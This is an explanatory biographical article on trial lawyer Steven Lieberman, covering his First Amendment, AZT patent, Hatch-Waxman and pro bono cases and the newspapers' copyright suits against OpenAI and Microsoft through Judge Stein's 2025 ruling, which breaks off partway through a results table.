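# Steven Lieberman: from First Amendment and patent litigation to the newspapers' copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

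## Legal training and First Amendment work, 1984 to 1990

Steven Lieberman is an American trial lawyer and a shareholder at Rothwell, Figg, Ernst & Manbeck, an intellectual property firm in Washington, D.C. He is lead counsel for the New York Daily News and its sister papers, and co-lead counsel for The New York Times, in copyright suits against Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to *Steven Lieberman*, a profile in the lawyer directory Lawdragon, he and his colleagues filed six suits between December 2023 and December 2025 against those two companies and a third AI company, Perplexity AI. A central question in the newspapers' suits is whether a company may copy journalism without permission to train a language model, which means adjusting the model on large amounts of text so that it learns to predict and produce text. As of November 2026 the court had not ruled on that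 question. Earlier in his career, in the 1980s, Lieberman defended publishers in lawsuits over what they had printed.

### Copyright, patents, libel and the course of a lawsuit

Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas. A newspaper that breaks a story can sue a rival that copies its sentences, but not one that reports the same events in its own words. A patent covers an invention for a limited term, and a company that arrives at the same invention independently still infringes. A libel plaintiff must show that the defendant published a false statement of fact that damaged the plaintiff's reputation. Public officials must also prove "actual malice", which under the US Supreme Court's 1964 decision in New York Times v. Sullivan means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A newspaper is usually the defendant in a libel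 case, where it relies on the First Amendment, but it is the one suing when someone copies its articles.

Copyright infringement can be direct, where the defendant copies a protected work, or contributory, where the defendant is liable for other people's copying. In a chatbot case, the direct claim covers the company's own copying of articles, for instance to assemble training data, and the contributory claim covers copying by users who get the chatbot to reproduce an article.

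Fair use is the defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Congress told judges to weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copied work (factual writing gets less protection than fiction)
- how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was
- the effect on the market for the original, or on its value

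There is no formula for weighing these factors. Much of the argument about the purpose factor is over whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different aim instead of substituting for the original.

A federal civil suit begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's factual allegations and legal claims. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to reject claims that would fail even if the allegations were true. Claims that survive go to discovery, when each side must hand over documents, data and testimony. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on issues where the material facts are not in real dispute. Whatever remains goes to trial, though most cases end earlier. New York's state courts follow much the same sequence, and the main case of Lieberman's early career went through every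 stage except trial.

### Princeton, Columbia and Cahill Gordon

Lieberman graduated summa cum laude from Princeton in 1980 and from Columbia Law School in 1984, according to *Steven Lieberman*, a biography on the site of The Sedona Conference, a legal research group. He studied politics at Princeton. The Legal 500's *Steven Lieberman*, a directory entry whose text Rothwell Figg supplied, adds that he was named a Stone Scholar, an academic honour at Columbia, in all three years of law school. *A Better Place* (Henderson, 2012), a magazine profile that draws on interviews with Lieberman, reports that as an undergraduate he considered medicine and teaching history but was more drawn to constitutional law.

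After Columbia, Lieberman clerked for a judge in the Southern District of New York, the federal trial court in Manhattan. Henderson does not name the judge. Clerks research the law and help draft rulings, so the job gave Lieberman an inside view of the court where the suits against OpenAI and Microsoft are now pending.

In 1985 Lieberman joined the New York firm Cahill Gordon & Reindel, where he worked under Floyd Abrams, already one of the country's best-known First Amendment lawyers. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Floyd Abrams* highlights his work on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop The New York Times from publishing a secret government history of the Vietnam War. According to Henderson, Lieberman spent about half his time at the firm on First Amendment matters.

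Lieberman's first pro bono case came on his first day. Avi Weiss, a rabbi and activist, called for help placing a Hanukkah menorah in a New York City park where the city had banned them. Lieberman took the request to Abrams, who asked whether the client could pay. "And I said, 'No. Is that important?'" Lieberman told Henderson. Abrams let him go ahead. After Lieberman threatened to sue, the city relented and the menorah went up.

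Henderson writes that this opened the way for similar displays, but that is harder to accept without qualification, because the city backed down before any court ruled and the episode set no legal precedent. New York also wasn't hostile to public menorahs in general during that decade. St. Louis Jewish Light's *In 1980s, menorah on public square caused a stir* describes New York's mayor, Edward Koch, telling an audience that he was proud of the one at Fifth Avenue and Central Park. The ban may have applied only to a particular park, or Koch may have been speaking after the city reversed its position. The details of the dispute come from Lieberman's own recollection 27 years later.

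### Gross v. New York Times

The libel case is much better documented. In late January and early February 1985, Times reporter Philip Shenon published a four-part investigation of about 15,000 words into Elliot Gross, New York City's chief medical examiner. Sam Roberts, another reporter, wrote several follow-up articles, and the coverage continued until February 1986. It dealt mainly with eleven autopsies, seven of them on people who had died in police custody. Pathologists inside and outside Gross's office told the paper that his reports were misleading or wrong, and some believed he was shielding the police.

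Justice Rubin, who later wrote an appeal ruling in the case, quoted the articles at length. One was about Eleanor Bumpurs, a 66-year-old woman whom police officers shot dead while trying to evict her. Jon Pearl, the pathologist who examined her, concluded that two shotgun blasts had hit her, because he counted wounds from at least ten pellets and a single round holds nine. Pearl said that Gross told him to remove the number of wounds from the stated cause of death, which made it consistent with the police account of a single hit. Another article was about Michael Stewart, 25, whom transit police had arrested for writing graffiti. He arrived at the hospital hogtied, bruised and unconscious, and died 13 days later. Gross announced that he had found no evidence that Stewart died of his injuries. A doctor working for Stewart's family called that a lie.

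Official investigations followed, four by Rubin's count, and all of them cleared Gross of crime and professional misconduct. Koch dismissed him in 1987 anyway. Gross had sued in 1986, filing a 60-page complaint that sought $250 million. The defendants were the Times, Shenon, Roberts, two editors, and some of the people the articles had quoted. In June 1988 the trial judge, Justice Elliott Wilk, dismissed the claims against nine of the quoted critics.

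The Times then moved to dismiss the claims against itself and its journalists. For that motion, it did not contest Gross's reading of what the articles stated and implied. It argued that criticism of his procedures, medical conclusions and motives was opinion, and that libel law covers only provably false statements of fact. Wilk agreed in June 1991, reasoning that experts disagreed about the causes of these deaths and that the articles had given readers the evidence behind each criticism.

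Motive was difficult because writing that an official deliberately issued false reports comes close to alleging a crime, and a publisher cannot escape liability for a false accusation of crime by phrasing it as opinion. Wilk distinguished specific charges of criminal conduct from speculation about why someone acted, because only the charges can be checked. He added that free discussion was even more important when an official with Gross's duties might have committed crimes.

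The Appellate Division, New York's intermediate appeal court, upheld the dismissal in 1992. Rubin relied on a distinction in New York law between "pure opinion", which comes with the facts it rests on, and "mixed opinion", which implies that the writer knows damaging facts the reader does not. Mixed opinion can support a libel claim, but pure opinion can do so only if the writer has misrepresented or grossly distorted the facts given. The Times articles had named the critics, given their credentials and described the incidents, so Rubin classed the criticism as pure opinion. He considered words such as "lied" and "cover-up" too vague to amount to an accusation of crime.

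The weakness in this reasoning was that, although pathologists can differ over what killed someone, whether Gross told Pearl to reword a report is a question of fact. In October 1993, seven years into the suit, the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, reversed the dismissal 5–0 (82 N.Y.2d 146). The opinion defence, which had succeeded twice, now failed. *New York high court breathes new life into libel suit against medical examiner* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1993) reports that the judges found assertions of objective fact in the articles and held that these could support a libel claim if they proved false.

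The Times now had to defend how its reporters had worked. Lieberman described this phase in an article he wrote with two other Times lawyers, Dean Ringel and George Freeman, for the Media Law Resource Center's newsletter on libel defence, *LDRC LibelLetter December 1999*. Their article is the winning side's account, though it quotes the judge's ruling in detail. The first phase of discovery covered only actual malice. Gross's lawyers questioned Shenon under oath for eleven days, Roberts for five, and the editors A. M. Rosenthal and Peter Millones for two days each.

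The Times then asked for summary judgment. Gross replied that Shenon had "purposefully avoided" the truth by relying on people biased against him and by failing to investigate their charges properly. Courts can treat a reporter's deliberate avoidance of the truth as actual malice, but Wilk rejected the argument on the evidence in November 1999. Shenon had conducted more than 250 interviews and had sought out sources friendly to Gross or neutral. He had also written to doctors outside the city's pathology community, asking them to help him avoid unfounded charges. Before publication he interviewed Gross four times, on tape, and put the specific charges to him. Gross declined to discuss most of them.

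Gross appealed and lost. In *Gross v. New York Times Co* (2001), five judges of the New York Supreme Court's Appellate Division held unanimously that neither a failure to investigate certain sources nor some sources' ill will towards Gross showed that the journalists had serious doubts about what they published. The judges also ended the claim that Wilk had allowed to continue against the estate of Theodore Ehrenreich, a pathologist whom the Times had quoted.

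Henderson says only that the court dismissed the action on summary judgment. The case did end that way, but this account leaves out an early victory, its unanimous reversal and some fifteen years of litigation. The courts found that Gross could not prove the Times knew or suspected that it was publishing falsehoods, and they never had to decide whether the charges against him were true.

### Lieberman's part in the case

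Henderson writes that Lieberman worked on the defence of the 1986 suit and counts it among the cases that made his name. The best evidence of his involvement at a particular stage is the 1999 newsletter from the Media Law Resource Center, which lists him among the lawyers who represented the Times defendants, alongside Abrams, Ringel and Janet Beer of Cahill Gordon and Freeman of the Times. By then he had moved to Rothwell Figg. The list does not show what each lawyer did, including whether Lieberman drafted the opinion defence, prepared the reporters for their depositions or wrote the summary judgment papers.

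Other records name his colleagues. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press listed Abrams as media counsel when the Court of Appeals revived the suit in 1993, and the 2001 appeal ruling lists only Ringel for the Times. Lieberman can fairly be called one of the lawyers who defended the Times in Gross, and he can be firmly connected with the summary judgment phase, but crediting him personally with the result would go too far. His years at Cahill Gordon also overlapped with less of the case than a reader of the profile might suppose. All the rulings on the newspaper's own liability came in 1991 or later. He took his first patent case in 1990 and moved to Rothwell Figg shortly before that case went to trial, and Super Lawyers' *Steven Lieberman* dates his Washington licence to 1993.

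The Times kept Lieberman on its defence team after he changed firms and cities, and in 2012 he was still advising the paper, along with Fox News and The Wall Street Journal, on intellectual property. In Lawdragon's *Meet the Lawyers Suing ChatGPT Over the Use of Copyrighted Works*, he said that he started out as a First Amendment lawyer for media companies and that the Times came to him after ChatGPT launched.

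By then the paper needed him to argue against a fair use defence, which OpenAI and Microsoft rely on. The Supreme Court has described fair use as one of the ways copyright law makes room for free speech, so the defence has roots in the same First Amendment that Lieberman invoked for publishers in his first years in practice.

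## Patent, drug and pro bono cases at Rothwell Figg from 1990

Lieberman moved from press law into patents through a case about AZT, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 1987 as the first treatment for AIDS. Its maker, Burroughs Wellcome of North Carolina, used lawyers from Cahill Gordon and Rothwell Figg. Lieberman worked alongside the Rothwell Figg team, which recruited him. Henderson dates his work on the case to 1990, but the company did not sue until May 1991. Henderson may be off by a year, or Lieberman may have started while the company was preparing the suit.

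### The AZT patents

Burroughs Wellcome owned six US patents, naming five of its scientists as inventors, on preparations of AZT and ways of using the drug against HIV. Chemists already knew the compound's structure and how to make it, so Lieberman was speaking loosely when he told Lawdragon that he had represented "the company that invented AZT".

Two generic drug makers, Barr Laboratories and Novopharm, wanted to sell cheaper copies of AZT. The drug cost about $2,200 a year and Barr said it could halve the price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Companies Suing for Right to Market Generic AZT*, written during the trial. Both companies accepted that their products would infringe the patents if Burroughs Wellcome had named the right inventors. They argued that Burroughs Wellcome had left out scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research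 agency.

The omission mattered because each co-inventor of a patented invention, or an employer that holds that person's rights, may use it. In July 1991 the NIH licensed whatever rights it had in AZT to Barr. If NIH scientists were co-inventors, Barr could rely on that licence and would not need Burroughs Wellcome's permission. Novopharm, which had no licence, argued that Burroughs Wellcome had left the scientists out to deceive the patent office, which would make the patents unenforceable.

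The dispute depended on what had happened by February 1985. *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (Days, Hunger and colleagues, 1995), which government lawyers filed in the Supreme Court, describes how Burroughs Wellcome first tried AZT on mouse viruses thought to resemble HIV and found that it worked at low concentrations. The company could not test AZT on HIV in human cells, so on February 4 it sent a sample, named "Compound S", to Samuel Broder of the NIH, who could. By February 6 the company had drafted a British patent application that described using AZT against HIV and gave doses. Broder's colleague Hiroaki Mitsuya then ran the test, and on February 20 Broder told the company that the compound was active against the virus.

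The NIH scientists might be co-inventors if the invention was complete only on February 20, but not if it was already complete on February 6. In patent law, inventorship depends on "conception", the point at which an inventor has a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. Barr and Novopharm argued that in a field as unpredictable as drug research, nobody has reached that point without good reason to expect the idea to work, and that mouse viruses were a poor guide to HIV. Burroughs Wellcome replied that conception required only a description full enough for a skilled person to carry out the invention, and that the NIH test only confirmed that the invention worked.

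### Who decided the AZT case

The trial opened before a jury in New Bern, North Carolina, on June 28, 1993. Lieberman recalled in Lawdragon that the lawyers had to explain "very high-level chemistry and biotech issues" to the jurors. He is not a scientist, and described himself to Henderson as "not very knowledgeable technologically". When his children were between seven and twelve, he tried out his arguments on them. If they could not follow an argument, or thought the other side should win, he knew the argument was no good.

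The jury never reached a verdict. On July 22, 1993, Judge Malcolm Howard granted Burroughs Wellcome judgment as a matter of law, which a judge may do when no reasonable jury could find for the other side (Howard, 1993, *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.*). The trial was entering its fourth week, and Burroughs Wellcome had not finished presenting its case. The parties expected the trial to last another six to eight weeks, and Howard thought it was probably costing them more than $100,000 a day.

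Howard could stop there because the two sides agreed that their only real dispute was over the legal meaning of conception. He held that conception doesn't require an inventor to have reason to believe an idea will work. Barr and Novopharm had based their defence on evidence that the mouse tests predicted little, and their lawyers conceded that the companies could not meet their burden of proof under Howard's definition. He considered written summaries of the evidence they wanted to present, then ruled against them.

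Lieberman has said that "we won that case after a four-week jury trial". His side did win, and the trial lasted about four weeks. The judge took the case away from the jury and decided it on a point of law, though Lieberman's wording suggests a jury verdict.

The challengers appealed to the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country. In *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (40 F.3d 1223), Judge Haldane Mayer (1994) agreed with Howard about conception and upheld the judgment on five of the six patents. He objected to Howard's description of the NIH scientists as merely a "pair of hands" and credited them with considerable skill. But they were not co-inventors of the uses in those five patents, because their brief test had only confirmed what the draft application already disclosed.

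The sixth patent covered the use of AZT to raise a patient's count of T-cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys. NIH researchers had reported this effect from a patient trial in July 1985, and the evidence conflicted on whether the company's scientists had thought of it first. Mayer sent that question back to the trial court. He also cancelled the judgment against Novopharm's American subsidiary because nobody had shown that it infringed. Judge Alan Lourie, who dissented on the sixth patent, considered the rise in T-cells an inevitable result of treating HIV with AZT. He warned that Burroughs Wellcome might lose its exclusivity in practice if the trial court added NIH scientists as inventors.

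The Supreme Court asked the government for its opinion. Although the NIH had licensed Barr and the government wanted affordable AZT, Days and colleagues advised the justices not to take the case, arguing that the Federal Circuit had interpreted the law correctly. In January 1996, the Court declined to hear it. The Pharma Letter's *US court denies and Barr Lab's and Novopharm's hearings for GW generic* (1996) reports that the two generic companies accepted that this effectively ended their challenge to patents lasting until 2005. The decision was a major victory for Burroughs Wellcome, by then part of Glaxo Wellcome, even though the sixth patent remained unresolved.

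Lieberman was part of a large team. E. Anthony Figg, a name partner at Lieberman's new firm, argued the appeal, and Lieberman is listed after him on the brief. Howard's order lists two other lawyers for the company, Thomas Curnin of Cahill Gordon and Mark Ash.

### How an Orange Book listing delays a generic drug

In the AZT case Lieberman helped a brand-name company keep generics off the market. About a decade later he represented a generic maker, Mylan, against Bristol-Myers Squibb in a dispute over the anti-anxiety drug BuSpar.

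Both disputes arose under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, which lets a generic company rely on the safety and effectiveness data of the original drug. The generic company only has to show that its copy is equivalent. In return, the Act gives brand-name companies a way to enforce their patents before the copy goes on sale. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which brought its own charges against Bristol, described how this worked at the time:

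1. The brand-name company submits patents on its drug to the FDA, which lists them in a publication known as the Orange Book.
2. A generic company that wants to sell before a listed patent expires must certify that the patent is invalid or that its product will not infringe it, and must notify the patent holder.
3. If the patent holder sues within 45 days, the FDA cannot approve the generic for 30 months, unless the patent expires or the generic company wins in court sooner.

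The delay is automatic, even if the suit is weak. The FDA also does not check whether a patent meets the legal conditions for listing, such as covering the drug or a way of using it. A company could therefore delay competition with a patent that should never have been in the Orange Book.

### Mylan against Bristol-Myers Squibb

Bristol's patent on BuSpar was due to expire in November 2000. Petersen (2003), in *Bristol-Myers Squibb to Pay $670 Million to Settle Lawsuits*, reports that Mylan was loading trucks with its generic version when the patent office granted Bristol another patent, twelve hours before the old one expired. The new patent covered a substance the body makes after a patient swallows the drug. Bristol immediately submitted it to the FDA, which stopped the shipments.

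Mylan sued in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. In March 2001 the judge ordered Bristol to take steps to remove the patent from the Orange Book and the FDA to approve Mylan's product. Generic BuSpar reached the market about four months late.

Bristol appealed, and that October the Federal Circuit reversed the order. Judge Mayer, who had also written the AZT ruling, held in *Mylan Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Thompson* that neither the patent laws nor the Hatch-Waxman Act gave Mylan a right to bring such a suit. The decision left open whether Bristol had been entitled to list the patent. Generic versions were already on sale by the time of the reversal.

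Mylan also brought an antitrust counterclaim against Bristol, which had sued its generic rivals for infringing the new patent. A company may lawfully use a valid patent on its product to keep competitors out, but Mylan accused Bristol of prolonging its monopoly by listing a patent that didn't cover its product. States and consumers brought their own antitrust suits. The states also challenged a 1994 agreement in which Bristol had paid another generic company not to compete. The FTC put that payment at more than $70 million.

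In January 2003 Bristol agreed to pay $535 million to end the BuSpar litigation, along with $135 million over the cancer drug Taxol. It said that its actions had been "entirely lawful" and that it was settling to avoid the risk of further litigation. The BuSpar payment was more than double the drug's sales in the four extra months, according to Pink Sheet's trade report *BuSpar Antitrust Settlement Is Two-Times Sales During Extended Patent Life*.

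### Who received the $535 million

Lieberman's profiles present the $535 million as the main result of the case. Henderson, who calls him Mylan's lead counsel, describes it as a settlement with Mylan and class action groups. LMG Life Sciences, a lawyer directory, also lists 29 state attorneys general among the recipients and attributes the payment to Lieberman's representation of Mylan.

Mylan's own share was far smaller. Mylan (2003) announced that it had received $35 million and a royalty-free licence under any Bristol patents that applied to generic BuSpar. According to Mylan's annual report, the $35 million also settled the companies' dispute over generic Taxol.

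The states received much more. A later letter to the court from the New York Attorney General, *In re Buspirone Antitrust Litigation*, put their payment at $100 million, while the National Association of Attorneys General lists it as $93 million. If the payments to Mylan and the states both came out of the $535 million, roughly $400 million remained, presumably for the class action plaintiffs. Another generic maker, Watson, had settled separately in April 2002 for $32 million and a licence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Watson Reaches Pact to Sell Generic BuSpar* (2002).

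Lieberman's client received less than 7% of the reported $535 million, which covered settlements with many plaintiffs, who had their own lawyers and in some cases additional grievances. The licence also had value, because it removed the risk that Bristol's patents would force Mylan's product off the market.

### The changes to the Hatch-Waxman Act

Henderson also lists amendments to the Hatch-Waxman Act among the results of the case. Congress changed the law in December 2003 so that brand-name companies could no longer get a 30-month delay from a patent they submitted after a generic company had applied for approval. The changes also allowed a generic company sued for infringement to counterclaim to have an Orange Book listing corrected or removed.

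The first change dealt with last-minute listings like the one that had stopped Mylan's trucks in the BuSpar dispute, and the second gave generic companies a remedy that the Federal Circuit had denied Mylan in 2001. In a later court brief, Mylan still complained that brand-name companies overstated their patents and that the FDA did not police what they submitted.

The dispute's connection to the reform is weaker than Henderson suggests, though. Petersen notes that in 2002, before Bristol agreed to pay, the Senate had overwhelmingly passed a bill to close such loopholes, and that its sponsors reintroduced it on the day Bristol announced the deal. The settlement therefore cannot have started the reform. BuSpar also wasn't the only example before Congress. In July 2002 an FTC study had identified eight drugs, three of them Bristol products, whose makers listed further patents after a generic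 company had applied. The dispute helped to show what was wrong with the law, and Mylan's defeat in 2001 probably did more than the settlement to show why generic companies needed a new remedy.

### Patent practice and media clients

Lieberman continued to represent both brand-name and generic drug companies. The Sedona Conference credits him with more than 30 Hatch-Waxman cases for them. His clients included Zeneca, in a case about the prostate cancer drug Casodex, and Mylan, in disputes over several other drugs.

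Lieberman has been lead counsel in more than 100 patent infringement cases, according to Chambers' *About Steven Lieberman* and the Legal 500 entry that Rothwell Figg supplied. Neither profile lists the cases. The number of suits can also exceed the number of disputes, because a patent holder often sues each generic drug company separately. The AZT trial, for example, combined three suits over the same patents.

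Part of this work takes place at the patent office instead of in court. Inter partes review, which Congress created in the America Invents Act of 2011, allows anyone except a patent's owner to ask the office to cancel the patent. The challenger can argue only that earlier patents or printed publications show the invention was not new or was obvious. A panel of administrative judges first decides whether the challenge is strong enough to proceed. If it is, the panel normally rules within a year, without a jury. The standard of proof is also lower than in court, where challengers need clear and convincing evidence.

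Rothwell Figg claims "favorable outcomes" for Lieberman in 89% of these reviews when he acts for the challenger and 91% when he acts for the patent owner. The entry does not give the number of cases, the period they cover or the definition of a favourable outcome. A settlement, or a decision that cancels only part of a patent, might count as favourable for either side. Without those details, the percentages cannot be compared with other lawyers' results.

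Lieberman kept his media clients while he built the patent practice. Chambers names The New York Times, NBCUniversal, HBO, ViacomCBS and Bloomberg, and the Legal 500 adds Dow Jones, Forbes and others, some of them former clients. He told Lawdragon that he and his colleagues had advised about 20 media companies on intellectual property and technology for years before ChatGPT appeared. The profiles describe this work in general terms, as patent litigation, electronic commerce and privacy, and name no patent or internet case he handled for these companies before the AI suits.

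### Pro bono cases

In 2012 pro bono work made up about a tenth of Lieberman's caseload, according to Henderson. Much of it concerned Jewish causes. Shmuel Herzfeld, a Washington rabbi, told her he had called on Lieberman so often that he had lost count of the cases.

One of them involved Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, two officials of the pro-Israel lobbying group AIPAC. Prosecutors accused them of gathering classified national security information and disclosing it to Israel. The government wanted to hold much of the trial in secret, limiting what the public could see of witnesses and documents. In 2007 Lieberman filed an amicus brief, an outside party's submission, on behalf of Amcha, a Jewish activist group. He compared the prosecution to that of Alfred Dreyfus, the French Jewish officer wrongly convicted of treason in 1894, and warned that "secret evidence" could deepen anti-Jewish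 feeling in the United States. The court later dismissed the case, though Henderson does not attribute the dismissal to the brief.

Lieberman told Henderson that the pro bono case he was proudest of was one he lost. The Nazis murdered an estimated half a million Jews at the Belzec death camp in occupied Poland in 1942, then burned the bodies and scattered the ashes across the site. Plans for a memorial there included a path cut 30 feet into the ground. Lieberman sued for some of the victims' families to stop the digging, which he called a desecration of the graves and a violation of Jewish law. A US district court dismissed the suit.

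A later case also concerned a burial ground, the Moses African Cemetery in Maryland, which holds the remains of formerly enslaved people and their descendants. Lieberman represents a local group, the Bethesda African Cemetery Coalition, and the pastor of Macedonia Baptist Church. By Rothwell Figg's account in the Legal 500, he won a preliminary injunction from a county court that blocked the sale of the site unless the seller complied with a state statute, and later argued the case before the Supreme Court of Maryland. The majority found that the state's common law, which judges develop through their decisions, prohibits desecrating the remains of the dead. It allowed the coalition to amend its complaint to make that claim and to seek an order against continuing desecration. The coalition still had to prove the desecration, and the firm does not mention whether the injunction against the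 sale survived.

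## From advising publishers on AI to suing OpenAI and Microsoft, 2018 to early 2025

Lieberman's work on AI grew out of his many years representing media companies. He told Lawdragon in 2025 that he and a colleague, Jennifer Maisel, had begun advising those clients on AI "about six or seven years ago", around 2018 or 2019. At first they mainly warned clients that AI kept coming up in the firm's technology work and that the clients should start thinking about it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about 20 media clients asked them for help.

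Maisel studied information science, worked on speech recognition and built language models before she went to law school. She told Lawdragon that she hated programming and wanted to get out. She joined Rothwell Figg as a patent attorney in 2012, became a partner in 2020 and now co-chairs its AI practice. Her first copyright work there concerned open-source software and data sets.

In the AI cases, Maisel explains the technology to Lieberman, who uses her explanations in argument. Maisel credits him with planning a case several steps ahead and knowing where to press in a negotiation. Lieberman says he doubts that any lawyer in the United States understands AI better than Maisel does. About 15 other lawyers at the firm support them.

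### Views on using AI responsibly

Much of the practice involves advising companies that use AI themselves. Lieberman said he helps them avoid exposing their trade secrets or infringing other people's copyrights. He sees a great deal of potential liability because so many federal and state regulations apply to different uses of AI.

Lieberman gave Lawdragon two examples of future problems. The government might use AI to track people's medical information and then prosecute them based on it. Insurers might use AI to analyse how each driver accelerates and brakes, and charge every customer a different price. He did not propose a rule for either case, but advised thinking such uses through beforehand and sometimes setting "bright-line rules" about what a company will not do with AI. He said that an hour's seminar with the marketing staff can save a client ten years of litigation.

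Lieberman also predicted that AI would enlarge legal departments. At a training session for one client's in-house lawyers, the general counsel said AI would halve the department. Lieberman told them she would have to double it to deal with the new risks. He says "that's turned out to be true" but gave no figures, and he sells advice on those risks.

### How AI products use newspaper articles

The newspapers' suits concern two uses of their articles. The first is training, in which a company collects text from the web, stores copies and gives the model part of an article at a time. The company adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, until the model predicts the next word accurately. A trained model usually produces new sentences, but with the right prompt it may reproduce a long passage from its training text almost word for word. This is called regurgitation,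 and the newspapers treat it as evidence that the parameters contain copies of their articles.

The second use, retrieval-augmented generation, happens when someone asks a chatbot a question. The software searches for relevant web pages and passes their text to the model with the question, and the model writes the answer. Court filings also call this "grounding". It lets a chatbot draw on an article that a newspaper posted that morning, long after the model's training ended. Microsoft's Copilot works this way, as did a ChatGPT feature called Browse with Bing.

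A court could therefore rule that training is fair use but that a chatbot infringes copyright when it retrieves an article and repeats it to a reader.

### The Times and Daily News complaints

The New York Times tried to negotiate a licence fee with OpenAI before going to court, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft, OpenAI ask federal judge to toss news orgs' copyright claims* (2025). The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023. OpenAI said the talks had been "productive", Courthouse News reported at the time. The New York Times' *Complaint* (2023) names Susman Godfrey and Rothwell Figg as its counsel. The two firms lead the case together.

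Rothwell Figg leads the second case itself. On April 30, 2024, eight newspapers belonging to MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing also sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The plaintiffs include the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, the Denver Post and the Orlando Sentinel. Lieberman signed their *Complaint* (Daily News, 2024), which also lists Maisel and five other lawyers from the firm.

In both suits, the newspapers accused the companies of direct, contributory and vicarious copyright infringement. Vicarious infringement means profiting from infringement one has the power to control. The newspapers also alleged that the companies had removed copyright management information, such as authors' names and copyright notices. The other two claims in both suits were unfair competition and trademark dilution, which is damage to a famous name, in this case by attaching it to inaccurate writing.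 The Daily News plaintiffs added a dilution claim under New York law. OpenAI called their suit a "copycat" of the Times case.

The Daily News plaintiffs used a list OpenAI had published to estimate how much of their work the company had copied. They counted 145,220 entries from their websites in WebText, a data set OpenAI built to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. More than 44,000 of those entries came from the New York Daily News.

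Their examples of copied output include a Denver Post article about a lunar eclipse. The newspaper posted it on March 22, 2024, and two days later Copilot reproduced the entire text, according to the complaint. The underlying model's training data ended in December 2023, so Copilot must have retrieved the article from the web.

The complaint also gives examples of false attribution. Asked which infant lounger the Chicago Tribune recommended, ChatGPT named the Boppy Original Newborn Lounger, which the complaint links to infant deaths and a 2021 recall. The Tribune had never recommended it. The question's premise that the Tribune had recommended a lounger may have encouraged the error, but a parent could easily ask the same thing.

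The Daily News plaintiffs asked for damages, the companies' profits from the infringement, a permanent injunction, and the destruction of every model and training set that incorporates their articles. The Times alleged billions of dollars in damages without naming a sum, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Times Sues Microsoft, OpenAI for Copyright Breaches* (2023). Federal law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, so the total could be very large.

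### Paying for chips but not for content

Lieberman's main public argument appears on the second page of the Daily News complaint. He and his colleagues write that OpenAI and Microsoft pay for the computers, specialised chips, electricity, buildings and programmers they need to run their products, but expect to use the newspapers' journalism for nothing.

This is effective rhetoric, but it assumes the answer to the legal question, because fair use allows some copying without payment, while nobody may take chips without paying. The lawyers also quote OpenAI's statement to a committee of Britain's House of Lords that it would be "impossible" to train leading models without copyrighted material. They describe it as testimony by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but their footnote cites a written submission from the company. The statement shows that OpenAI needed copyrighted text, but it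 does not establish that the company needed a licence to use it.

Lieberman's argument about the market has more legal weight. He told Lawdragon that AI companies were coming to realise they must pay for content, and he expected a payment system like the one for music: "Spotify pays. Napster didn't." By January 2025 the Associated Press, News Corp and Vox Media had made content deals with OpenAI, according to *'The New York Times' takes OpenAI to court* (Allyn, 2025). Such deals bear on the fourth fair use factor because they suggest a market for licences that unlicensed copying could damage. However, a newspaper loses a licence fee only if the law required a licence in the first place.

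Napster let people swap music files online until the courts found it liable for infringement in 2001. Lieberman called the AI cases "a lot like Napster and its theft of music", while accepting that the facts are "slightly different". The comparison works well for a chatbot that outputs a complete article, since Napster's users got complete songs and had less reason to buy them. It works less well for training, because a trained model mostly produces new text. On the other hand, Napster's users copied the songs, while the newspapers accuse OpenAI and Microsoft themselves of copying the articles.

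### The hearing of January 14, 2025

OpenAI and Microsoft asked the court to dismiss many of the claims. Judge Sidney Stein heard two and a half hours of argument on their motions, which also covered a third suit, brought by the Center for Investigative Reporting. Stein was not deciding fair use that day, though he agreed that it "ultimately would be the issue".

Maisel, speaking for the Times, said, "We have to follow the data," and compared this to following the money in a criminal case. Ian Crosby of Susman Godfrey, also for the Times, argued that chatbots were becoming a substitute for the newspaper and could divert 30% to 50% of online news traffic.

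Lieberman, representing the Daily News, focused on retrieval. "This allows for free riding," he told Stein. His point was that readers who get an article's text from a chatbot have little reason to visit the newspaper's site, so the AI company benefits from reporting someone else paid for. A link to the source may not solve the problem. The Daily News plaintiffs argue that naming the newspaper can make readers trust the chatbot's version and not click through.

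The companies' lawyers said that training was fair use because a model breaks text into small units and learns patterns from them. Joseph Gratz, for OpenAI, argued that the newspapers had obtained their examples only by coaxing ChatGPT, in the Times's case with a vast number of queries. He said that reproducing articles was "not what it is designed to do" and that ChatGPT "isn't a document retrieval system". That is a reasonable answer to complaints about regurgitated training text, but a poor one to Lieberman's point about retrieval, where the software fetches documents by design.

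Andrew Gass, also representing OpenAI, argued that some of the claims came too late. Copyright law sets a three-year limit, and the Times had written about OpenAI's technology more than three years before it sued. In *As OpenAI Is Sued by Media Companies Fair Use and First Amendment*, Lee (2025) reports that an unnamed Daily News lawyer replied that OpenAI had never explained how the Daily News should have known about the copying.

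### Judge Stein's ruling

Stein issued an order on March 26, 2025, and explained his reasons on April 4 in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). The newspapers' allegations were still untested. The order had the following results for Lieberman's clients.

| Claim | The Times | Daily News plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | Continues | Continues |
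| Vicarious infringement | Continues, unchallenged | Continues, unchallenged |
| Contributory infringement | Continues | Continues |
| Removing copyright management information | Dismissed | Continues against OpenAI only |
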